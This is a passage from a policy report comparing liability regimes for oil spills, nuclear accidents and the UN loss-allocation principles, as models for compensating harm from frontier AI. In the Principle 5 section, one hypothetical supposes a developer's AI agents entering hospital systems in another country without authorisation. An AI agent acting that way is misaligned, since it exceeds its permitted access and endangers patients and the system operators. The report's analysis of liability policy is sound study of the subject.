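The United States did not join the 1992 conventions, partly because they would have overridden stricter state laws. It relies instead on the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska. The Act makes a ship's owner and operator strictly liable, jointly and severally, and it also covers offshore wells, which the conventions do not. Companies must show that they have funds to pay. A backup trust fund is financed mainly by a tax of a few cents per barrel.

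The American scheme differs from the international one in three ways. Its caps are higher. A double-hulled tanker of 80,000 gross tons has a cap of about $200 million at the rate set in 2023, compared with $71 million under the Convention. Companies also lose the cap much more easily. Gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule is enough if it caused the spill, even if the fault was a contractor's. Finally, each state can impose further liability, and several have made it unlimited. States have less freedom to set safety rules. In *United States v Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down some of Washington State's requirements for tanker crews but left intact the states' power to impose liability.

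The Act also covers more kinds of loss. The government can claim the cost of restoring natural resources and the value the public loses while they recover, and a business can claim lost profits even if it owned none of the damaged property.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and left BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico leaking for 87 days. For an offshore well, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the company pay all clean-up costs but capped other damages at $75 million. BP's 2016 settlement with the federal government and five states included $8.1 billion for natural resources alone, more than 100 times the cap. BP has put its total cost at more than $65 billion, including clean-up and fines, to which the cap never applied.

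The cap did not limit what BP paid because BP waived it. BP had little to gain from invoking it, since proof that a broken safety rule had caused the spill would have removed the cap anyway, and in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. The company was also under heavy political pressure, and within two months of the explosion it had promised President Obama a $20 billion fund for claims. The fund paid about $6 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in its first year and a half, years before the court ruled on fault. Strict liability and BP's wealth both contributed to this speed.

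The Act never requires an offshore operator to prove that it can pay more than $150 million, so a smaller company might have met every financial requirement and still left most victims with nothing. In July 2010 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the liability cap for offshore wells, but the Senate never passed the bill. The cap has since risen with inflation to about $168 million.

There is no worldwide treaty on spills from wells. When the Montara well off Australia blew out in 2009, oil drifted towards Indonesia, and seaweed farmers there had to sue the operator in an Australian court and prove negligence. They won in 2021 and settled for A$192.5 million in 2022.

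### Did liability reduce spills?

Tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution advisory body, recorded an average of about 79 spills a year of more than seven tons in the 1970s and about six a year in the 2010s, although ships carried more oil by then. The case for crediting the liability rules is weak because so much else changed at the same time.

Double hulls are the most obvious alternative explanation. The Oil Pollution Act required them on new tankers, other countries soon did the same, and the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills led governments to retire single-hulled ships faster. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, estimated from American accidents that a double hull cuts the average spill from a tanker by 62%, and from a tank barge by 20%. They compared spill sizes once an accident had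 happened, so their estimate cannot explain why there are fewer accidents. Satellite navigation, better crew training, port inspections and oil companies' own vetting of ships probably all helped prevent accidents.

The best evidence that liability reduced spills is the timing of the decline. Spills in American waters fell sharply soon after 1990, when few tankers had double hulls. The US National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) therefore lists other causes, including owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them. But response plans became compulsory and inspections became stricter in the same few years, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill had frightened the whole industry. Spills also fell steeply in countries with the lower international caps on liability. American liability may still have had an effect, since many of the same tankers serve both markets,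 but the declines elsewhere make that effect very hard to measure.

Some evidence also pointed to the judgment-proof problem. In 1990 Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports, which meant relying on other companies' ships, whose owners might be poorer. That made the Act's requirement for proof of funds more important, but the established shipping insurers refused for years to provide the necessary guarantees, and new insurers entered the market only at the end of 1994.

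The record suggests that strict liability did not stop the oil trade and that the scheme got money to most victims of ordinary spills. There is stronger evidence that the double-hull rule improved safety than that liability did. Regulators could impose that rule because they knew which precaution worked, but they often lack such knowledge about a new technology.

### Tankers without insurance

The international scheme depends on tankers carrying real insurance and on somebody checking it. Western sanctions on Russian oil have made this less reliable since 2022, because many established insurers can no longer cover ships carrying Russian crude. Much of that crude now travels in a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful papers. IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts the fleet at 600 to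 1,100 ships. About 520 vessels of all kinds were on an international list of ships flying false flags. In January 2026, two shadow tankers loaded with crude needed help from tugs in the Mediterranean.

If such a ship causes a spill, the 1992 Fund may have to pay the owner's share as well, because no insurer covers it. For the 80,000-ton tanker above, that shifts a $71 million cost from the shipowner to oil importers. In November 2025, member states' delegates voiced deep concern about the Funds' exposure, according to CMI's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. A senior official nevertheless confirmed that the Funds would probably pay for an uninsured shadow fleet spill unless hostilities caused it (Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*).

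That condition mattered in 2026, when an explosion off Yemen on 8 June disabled the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker under sanctions that was taking about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India. The ship drifted for three weeks and ran aground in an Omani nature reserve, and by August its oil had reached the mainland. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives clean-up estimates of $200–500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer came forward.

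gCaptain's *Oil Spill From Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Could Rival Exxon Valdez* (2026) reports that the IOPC Funds told Reuters they would not contribute to the clean-up because the incident was being treated as an "act of war". That may be right, since the ship had passed close to two wars and security sources suspected a limpet mine. However, FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed this or claimed responsibility for an attack. The Fund Convention puts the burden of proof on the Fund, and Karat (2026) objects in *Nobody's Oil* that the Fund has published no reasoned finding. He writes that Oman itself is paying for the work on its shoreline.

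The Fund owes up to $279 million if the explosion was an accident or the work of a saboteur with no part in either war, but nothing if it was an act of war. Oman can ask its own courts to decide, as long as it sues within three years of the damage.

Oil importers still pay into the 1992 Fund when a shipowner's company is dissolved. India belongs to the Fund, so its refiners pay the levy on the crude they receive, whatever the condition of the ship that brought it. A levy on AI firms or their customers could have the same advantage. Oman's problem is the war exclusion, which removed the victims' last source of payment when the owner and the insurer had already disappeared.

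## Nuclear operator liability

After an oil spill, victims claim first against the shipowner but can sometimes pursue other companies too. Nuclear law holds only the operator, the company licensed to run the plant, liable to people harmed by a reactor accident, even if the operator was careful and a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. In return, most countries cap what the operator owes.

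### The treaty pattern

Governments wrote two similar treaties while the nuclear industry was young. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all countries. Under both, the operator is strictly liable and nobody else is liable to victims. The operator can recover the compensation it paid from a supplier only if their contract expressly says so. It can also recover it from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

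The operator has few defences. It owes nothing if war or insurrection caused the accident, but it is still liable if terrorism did. A court may reduce payment to a victim who was grossly negligent. The original treaties also excused the operator after an exceptional natural disaster, unless national law said otherwise, but later amendments removed that defence.

The operator must hold insurance or other security up to its cap. Claims go to the courts of a single country, normally the one where the accident happened, and other member states must enforce the judgments. Claims also have time limits, which matter because cancers can appear decades after exposure. The amended Paris Convention allows 30 years for claims over death or injury, up from ten, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*.

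Most Paris members also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. The current amounts date from 1 January 2022, when amendments agreed in 2004 took effect (Nuclear Energy Agency, *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents*, 2021).

| Layer | Who pays | Total available so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator, through its insurance or other security | At least €700 million |
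| Second | The country where the plant is | €1.2 billion |
| Third | All member countries, in shares based on their economies and reactor capacity | €1.5 billion |

The old minimum for an operator was about €6 million, though many countries had set higher figures. Dobson notes that Britain's cap was £140 million before it rose overnight to €700 million. Lower minimums apply to low-risk sites (€70 million) and to the transport of nuclear material (€80 million).

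A country can go beyond the treaties, and Germany, Switzerland and Japan put no limit on the operator's liability. But an operator may owe more than the money available to pay claims. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared the private money available in each country after an accident. The United States had $13.4 billion, Germany had about $2.8 billion, Japan had $1.1 billion, and China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, had $48 million.

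### The American bargain of 1957

The American scheme is older than both treaties, which borrowed from it. In the mid-1950s, no American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million of insurance. Insurers formed a pool that offered nuclear plants $60 million, but a bad accident could cost far more. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act therefore added a government guarantee of $500 million and capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million.

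Under the treaties, a victim cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor, a rule lawyers call legal channelling. The Act instead uses economic channelling, in which a victim can sue that firm but the operator's insurance pays whatever the firm owes. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the same insurance covered the owners and every company that had supplied designs, equipment or maintenance. Economic channelling leaves state tort law in place while sparing suppliers nearly all of the cost.

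American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that writes all the liability policies, thinks channelling also makes more insurance available. An insurer limits how much money it will risk on one accident. If every supplier needed its own policy, one accident might trigger many policies at once, so the pool would have to divide that money among them.

Economic channelling can still worry outsiders because it determines who pays but doesn't stop people from suing others. In July 2026, Japanese lenders were holding up a $40 billion plan for reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured them they would owe nothing, but had not put this in writing. The Act protects anyone who may be liable, so the lenders' risk is probably small.

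People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger held that a cap was a rational way to get private companies to build reactors. The Court also thought victims received a fair substitute for their ordinary rights, because they gained an assured fund and a commitment from Congress to step in if it ran out, whereas without the cap they might have had to claim against a bankrupt company.

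Before reaching that question, the Court had to decide whether the residents were entitled to sue. It held that they were, because the plants would probably not have gone ahead without the Act. In Shavell's terms, the cap had raised the activity level, as Congress intended.

### Adding up the two layers

The government's guarantee shrank as private money replaced it. In 1975 Congress created a second layer of cover, to which the owner of every large reactor must contribute after a serious accident at any of them. Contributions were initially capped at $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the second layer to $400 million. With $160 million of insurance, private cover then totaled $560 million, and large reactors no longer had a government guarantee.

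Both layers have since grown much larger. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: insurance for the site | | $0.5 billion |
| Second layer: deferred premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
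| Surcharge of 5% if that is not enough | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The 95 reactors are the 94 operating in mid-2025 and a closed one in California that still takes part. Each large reactor that joins or leaves changes the total by about $166 million.

Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The annual limit protects weaker companies. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the owners they examined could afford $20–50 million a year, but that smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more.

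Reactors of less than 100 megawatts are not in the second layer. One of the newest designs, from the American company NuScale, is a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules in force in early 2025, the plant would need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay any further damages up to the original $560 million, as under the 1957 arrangement.

If an accident costs more than the cap, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. An accident could well cost that much. In studies that plant owners submitted to the NRC, the off-site cost of the most extreme accident ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on the plant.

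Congress must periodically renew the Act for it to cover new reactors. In 2024 it extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, "with the change of a single number" (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). The draft of Arceneaux and colleagues' report had recommended extending it by only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as reactor designs changed.

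### Three Mile Island and the meaning of "extraordinary"

Unlike the treaties, the Price-Anderson Act removes the need to prove fault only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Congress added this rule in 1966, when many states still required victims to prove negligence. If the NRC declares such an occurrence, defendants lose most of their defences. Claimants then have to show only that the accident caused their injury or damage, and how much it cost.

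The rule's only major test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Money reached people quickly. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurance adjusters were ready to advance their living expenses. The insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The first layer easily covered the total of $71 million, which included $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses.

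All this happened without an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, which legally requires both a substantial release of radiation off the site and substantial damage there. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff estimated that even someone who kept moving to wherever the radiation was worst would generally have received about a tenth of the threshold dose. Probably no one outside the plant received more than about 75 millirem, which is less than people get from natural sources in a year. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) therefore found that the release was not substantial, and did not decide whether the losses from evacuation were.

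The ruling was a reasonable reading of the regulations, but it shows a flaw in them. An accident that releases little radiation can still force thousands of people from their homes, and their losses are just as large. *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, a law review article, argues for removing the test. The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC in July 1979 to declare the Three Mile Island accident extraordinary, and waited 21 years for a formal refusal (Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*).

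Below the threshold, victims rely on state law as federal courts have modified it. Arceneaux and colleagues say the threshold matters less than it did because almost all states now have strict liability. But they also report that most courts have asked whether the operator exceeded the federal limits on radiation doses. In those courts, an operator that stayed within the limits wins, even though compliance alone is not normally a defence.

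Proving causation is harder still. About 2,000 residents who blamed illnesses on Three Mile Island lost in court, largely because they could not show that they had received a harmful dose. Cancer is common, and a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other. A presidential commission that considered the problem in 1990 rejected small payments to everyone exposed, because people who never fell ill would get a windfall while those who did would get too little. It also rejected paying every exposed person who later developed cancer, since the industry would then pay for many cancers it had not caused. Another option was partial compensation for people whose cancers were possibly, but not probably, due to the accident. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

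Disputes like these have made nuclear claims expensive to resolve. From 1957 to 2018, ANI spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents. About $371 million of that went to investigating and defending claims, including $291 million for ten class actions. The insurers say most of the class actions had no legal basis. Even if they are right, a scheme with assured funds and little argument about fault can still spend more on lawyers and experts than on victims.

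### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above it. Estimates of the cap's value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it had been worth about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised it in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in 2008 was about $600,000.

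How much the liability cap saves a reactor's owner depends mostly on the probability and cost of accidents that have never happened in the United States, and no accident record is long enough to establish either. Suppose the worst accident at a reactor would cost $57 billion, about $40 billion more than the cap. If it happens once in a million years of operation, the cap saves the owner an average of $40,000 a year, and if it happens once in 10,000 years, $4 million. For an accident costing $200 billion, the saving at the higher frequency would be about $18 million a year.

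These sums also assume that the owner could pay the full damages if there were no cap. Most could not, so without the cap a catastrophe would bankrupt many of them, and whoever bears the loss now would still bear much of it. Suppliers such as General Electric have more assets to lose, so the cap may be worth more to them. The second layer partly offsets the cap's benefit to owners, because it makes them pay for accidents at other companies' plants, which ordinary tort law would never require.

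Supporters of the Act stress that it gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the industry still regards the liability limits as essential for building any new reactor. That is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates, because few investors would abandon a project costing billions over $600,000 a year. Investors must either think the risk is greater than those estimates imply or care much more about the worst case than the average.

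### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's 1961 law channels all claims to the operator and sets no cap on liability. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The law excuses operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply this exception. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was therefore liable for all the damage.

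In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, which was then about $160 billion.

| | ¥ trillion |
|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 |
| Dismantling the reactors and related work | 8.0 |
| Decontaminating land | 4.0 |
| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 |
| Total | 23.4 |

TEPCO had been required to hold cover of only ¥120 billion, about 0.5% of the cost of the accident. Its liability was unlimited in law, but its net assets before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion, so it could lose only about a tenth of the cost. Although it was one of the world's largest power companies, it was judgment-proof for an accident on this scale. Unlimited liability did not make it cautious enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and managers asked for more research instead of building defences.

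The government kept TEPCO in business through a new state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government gives this corporation bonds, which it cashes as TEPCO needs money to compensate victims. TEPCO receives the money as grants, so its accounts do not show a debt that would make it insolvent. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators pay the corporation yearly contributions, which go back to the Treasury over several decades. Taxpayers bear the interest. The government also took majority control of TEPCO in 2012 for ¥1 trillion, and hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its shares at a large profit.

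Japan therefore ended up with something like the American second layer, in which rival companies help pay for one operator's accident. American owners agreed to this in advance, whereas Japan imposed the obligation after the accident, when the other operators could no longer do anything to prevent it.

Some critics wanted TEPCO to go bankrupt so that its shareholders and lenders would bear more of the loss. Bankruptcy might have punished investors, but TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to be paid before other creditors, including the victims. A country that wants unlimited liability to discipline lenders as well as compensate victims has to change that order of priority before an accident.

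Victims did not have to prove that TEPCO was careless, and later court cases show how much that helped them. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable for failing to make TEPCO build defences, because a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. A month later, in a shareholder suit, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for ignoring the 2008 calculation. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty. The Supreme Court had already upheld the criminal acquittals of two of them. If compensation had depended on foreseeability, victims' claims could have failed after 14 years.

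The victims did have to litigate over the amount. In March 2022 the Supreme Court left in place awards of about ¥1.4 billion to some 3,700 people, more than the official guidelines had provided. A government panel then made the guidelines more generous. A Tokyo court also applied channelling in 2016, when it dismissed a suit by nearly 4,000 people against the reactors' makers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, because only the operator could be liable.

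### India and the suppliers

India was less willing to protect suppliers. In June 2010 a court gave seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary two-year sentences for the Bhopal disaster, and many Indians felt that the American parent company had escaped responsibility. Parliament was then considering a nuclear liability bill meant to attract foreign reactor makers, and that summer it passed the bill with a clause they had not wanted.

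India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act partly followed the usual pattern. Victims claimed against the operator, always a state-controlled company, which was strictly liable up to 15 billion rupees (about $320 million at the time). However, the operator could then recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. Another section kept other laws in force, and suppliers feared that it would let victims sue them directly in tort, with no cap on liability.

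American and French companies had expected to build large plants in India, but in the next 15 years none of them signed a final contract. Russia went on building at Kudankulam, in the south, under an agreement that predated the Act. The government tried to reassure suppliers with regulations that limited the operator's claims against them and, in 2015, with an insurance pool, but neither was enough.

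Liability was not the only reason. Foreign reactors were expensive, local people opposed several of the sites, the American manufacturer Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and France's Areva had to be rescued. The operator's right to recover its payments also doesn't fully explain the suppliers' alarm, because the operator could never recover more than it had paid, a modest sum for a multinational company. The threat of uncapped tort suits was probably more serious.

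In December 2025 Parliament replaced the Act with a law known as SHANTI, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. As in the treaties, an operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract says so or if an individual intended the damage. The cap on the operator's liability depends on the size of the reactor and reaches 30 billion rupees (about $330 million) for the largest. The government covers further damage up to a total of SDR 300 million (about $410 million).

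Opponents objected that a company selling a defective reactor would no longer face the consequences. Defenders of channelling reply that operators can negotiate for protection in their contracts. This is only partly convincing, because an operator whose liability is capped at $330 million has little reason to bargain for protection against a disaster costing billions. If foreign companies now start building in India, it will be hard to tell how much the new liability rule contributed, because Parliament changed the ownership rules at the same time.

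### Who inspects the plants

The cap makes outside monitoring more important. In the United States, three private organisations inspect nuclear plants alongside the NRC.

The first is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the liability insurance pool. Its engineers visit plants to assess risks and recommend improvements, as ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes. A plant's premium depends on the type, size and location of its reactors and on its operating record, including past radiation releases and regulatory performance. But size and location usually matter most, and an operator can do little about either once the plant is built. The pool also sets aside about three-quarters of each premium and refunds part of that reserve ten years later. The refund depends on claims against the whole industry, so an operator gains little by being safer than the others.

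The premium is also small, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a one-day shutdown costs its owner almost as much as a year of liability insurance.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the power companies it covers, has more at stake because it insures the plants themselves. The NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site since Three Mile Island. The clean-up there cost about $973 million, more than 20 times what the public received in compensation. NEIL has its own loss-prevention engineers. Members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral, and after a large loss NEIL can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium. Members therefore have good reason to care about one another's safety, though NEIL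 has never made such a demand, according to Business Wire.

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, to set standards and inspect members' plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' reactors, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and give the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives see their own plants' ratings alongside their rivals'. The insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the ratings when setting premiums.

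INPO has sometimes forced changes in a company's senior management. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan did not deal with the failures of senior management, and the chief executive soon left. Joseph Rees argued in his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that companies accept this treatment because another meltdown anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Under the second layer of Price-Anderson, an accident at any plant could also cost each company up to $166 million per reactor.

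American reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s, and no American commercial plant has had a meltdown since the accident. Insurance and peer inspection may explain only part of this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules, companies trained operators on better simulators, and owners had a strong commercial reason to keep reactors running. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and on some measures improved, when reactors moved from regulated monopolies to companies selling power in competitive markets. This suggests that the profit motive encouraged some of the same precautions as insurance and peer inspection.

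INPO also missed one of the most dangerous failures, as did NRC inspectors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant.

The evidence for INPO is therefore encouraging, but it cannot separate INPO's effect from the other changes after 1979. The evidence for liability insurers is weaker, which matters for Cristian Trout's proposal to apply a similar scheme to AI developers, because the proposal relies partly on insurers to monitor them. Unlike the liability pool, NEIL and INPO could draw on an operator's interest in protecting its own reactor, which it may destroy by neglecting safety even if it never has to pay for off-site damage.

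## The UN principles on sharing loss from hazardous activities

Governments wrote the space, oil and nuclear treaties one hazard at a time, so a new hazard has no treaty at first. The United Nations has a general text for such cases, eight principles adopted in 2006 by the International Law Commission, a group of 34 lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law. The principles cover who should pay when a lawful but hazardous activity in one country does damage in another. They recommend a no-fault regime centred on the operator, as in nuclear law, but they are not binding.

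### Harm without a wrong

The legal question arose before the Commission existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state, at least where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada paid compensation, although a private company ran the smelter.

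Lawyers still cite *Trail Smelter* as the source of the idea that states must ensure foreign victims of pollution are compensated. It is weaker evidence for liability without fault, because the tribunal described a duty that Canada owed, and Canada had agreed by treaty to carry out the tribunal's decision.

Breach of such a duty is a matter of state responsibility, which the Commission had been trying to codify since 1955. Pemmaraju (2023), the member who led the later work, recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. By 1970 Roberto Ago, who then led the work on state responsibility, had seen that rules about wrongful acts could not deal with harm from lawful space or nuclear activities. The Commission therefore opened a separate topic in 1978 on the "injurious consequences" of acts that international law does not prohibit. *Reparations,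 Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) adds a political reason for keeping the topics apart. Members could not agree on what states owed to foreign investors or to neighbours harmed by new technology, so they confined the work on state responsibility to the consequences of a breach and left open what the duties were.

Work on the new topic soon stalled over who should pay. Julio Barboza, who took it over in 1985, first proposed that states should be strictly liable. Governments objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries were also worried by Bhopal, where a foreign multinational had controlled the plant and understood its dangers better than the Indian government did. If the gas had crossed a border, a rule of state liability would have made India pay. Barboza next proposed making a state liable only if it knew or could have known of the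 risk, then proposed presuming that it knew. Neither version satisfied these countries. By the mid-1990s he had settled on making the state responsible for its own lack of care and having the operator pay for the harm regardless of fault.

In 1997 the Commission split the topic into prevention and compensation, and took prevention first because it was closer to completion. Most governments that commented wanted the Commission to finish the work on compensation too. The Czech Republic, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the few that preferred to drop that work.

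### Prevention first, then payment

The International Law Commission (2001) drafted the prevention articles in the form of a treaty. They cover activities that risk significant transboundary harm. A state must authorise such an activity before it begins, have someone assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. Those countries cannot veto the project. The standard is due diligence, so a state that took all appropriate measures has complied even if an accident follows.

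The 2001 articles are essentially negligence law for governments, and they leave the same gap. Harm can occur even when a state has met its obligations, because a precaution may prove inadequate or because nobody may have been able to identify the danger when the state gave its permission. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) start from the assumption that the state of origin, where the activity takes place, did everything the 2001 articles require.

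The Commission wrote the second text as non-binding principles because it had to cover every hazard that lacked a treaty, and different hazards need different arrangements. A binding text would also have required countries to harmonise their tort law, which the Commission thought very difficult. It expected more governments to accept the substance if the text was called principles. It also declined to determine which principles were already customary law, which binds states because they follow it as an obligation.

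### The eight principles

The first three principles set out the scope, definitions and purposes, which are to compensate victims promptly and adequately and to protect the environment. An activity counts as hazardous if it is fairly likely to cause significant harm or has a small chance of causing a disaster. The Commission refused to list hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

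Principle 4 contains the liability regime. It asks each state to do the following:

1. ensure that victims abroad can get prompt and adequate compensation
2. make the operator, or another suitable person, liable without proof of fault
3. require that person to hold insurance or other financial security
4. require an industry-wide compensation fund where appropriate
5. ensure that more money is available if all this is not enough

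Each of these is less strict than it sounds. Compensation can be "adequate" without covering the full loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to the damage. A state may cap liability, although the Commission warns that a low cap could become "a licence to pollute". It may also keep the usual defences, such as war, an exceptional natural disaster, or harm caused wholly by a third party's deliberate wrongdoing. The state has to find the extra money, but it need not come from the state's own budget.

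The Commission also recognized that an industry fund works badly when the industry has very few members, and suggested taxing the industry's customers instead. That would matter for frontier AI, because a levy on a handful of developers might raise far less after a catastrophe than the American levy on 95 nuclear reactors.

Under Principle 5, when an emergency occurs, the state of origin must promptly notify the affected countries and ensure that someone responds, and those countries must do what they can to limit the damage. Principle 5 uses "shall" where Principle 4 uses "should", because the duty to warn has much firmer support in existing law. If an American developer found that its agents had entered hospital systems in Australia, the US government would have to tell the Australian government. But it could do so only if the developer had reported the incident, so the duty is of little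 use without domestic reporting rules.

Under Principle 6, foreign victims should have access to relevant information and to remedies in the courts of the state of origin that are at least as good as those for local victims. The Commission concedes that equal treatment does little for foreign victims if the local remedies are poor. It also recommends that states consider quicker routes, such as claims commissions, because litigation over the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker that spilled its cargo off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years. Under Principle 7, governments should write treaties for particular hazards, with supplementary funds in case the operator's money runs out. Under Principle 8, they should pass the necessary laws and apply them without discrimination.

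### Why the operator and not the state

States accept direct liability essentially only for space objects, and the Commission did not extend that model. Its main reason for placing liability on the operator is that whoever creates a high risk for profit should bear the consequences. If the operator pays, the price of its product includes the cost of accidents, and governments do not subsidise the hazard. The operator also usually has the most control over the risk.

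The Commission argues for removing the fault requirement because proving fault would require victims to understand a complex technology whose workings the industry "closely guards as a secret". That description fits frontier AI developers well. The Commission is more cautious about deterrence, noting that people generally assume strict liability makes operators manage risk better, but that this may not always be true.

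Two disasters in 1986 suggest that it is easier to get compensation from a company than from a state. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April, several European governments compensated their own citizens but never made a formal claim against the Soviet Union. In November, water used to fight a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine as far as the Netherlands. Sandoz settled more than 1,000 claims privately for 36 million German marks. The comparison is imperfect, since Sandoz was a rich company with a reputation to protect and the fire caused far smaller losses. A poorer operator might have left the victims with nothing, which is why the principles also call for insurance and funds.

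### What states have done with the text

The General Assembly took note of both texts but has not turned either into a treaty. Its legal committee, the Sixth Committee, debated them together in October 2019 and October 2022. The 2022 debate was held under a resolution recorded in the committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022). The committee's meeting summaries, *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2026), show no discussion of the subject from November 2025 to June 2026. The United States has argued in past debates that both texts go beyond existing law and should remain non-binding.

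Courts have used the prevention half of the UN's work much more than the half on sharing loss. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had authorised mills on a shared river without first informing Argentina, as their treaty required. But it found no unlawful pollution and awarded no money, so a country that proves a breach of procedure may get only a declaration. In July 2025 the same court advised that states have a duty under customary international law to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that breaching it can lead to reparations. The Institute of International Law (2025), an association of leading scholars and judges, relied on that opinion and the 2001 articles in a resolution.

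The compensation half has no comparable record. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, for example, the judges held that a state that sponsors a mining company and supervises it diligently owes nothing if the company cannot pay for the damage. They suggested a trust fund to cover the loss. The Commission had recommended nearly five years earlier that states ensure extra money for such cases, but the judges did not find that the law required states to do so.

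### Does AI harm have "physical consequences"?

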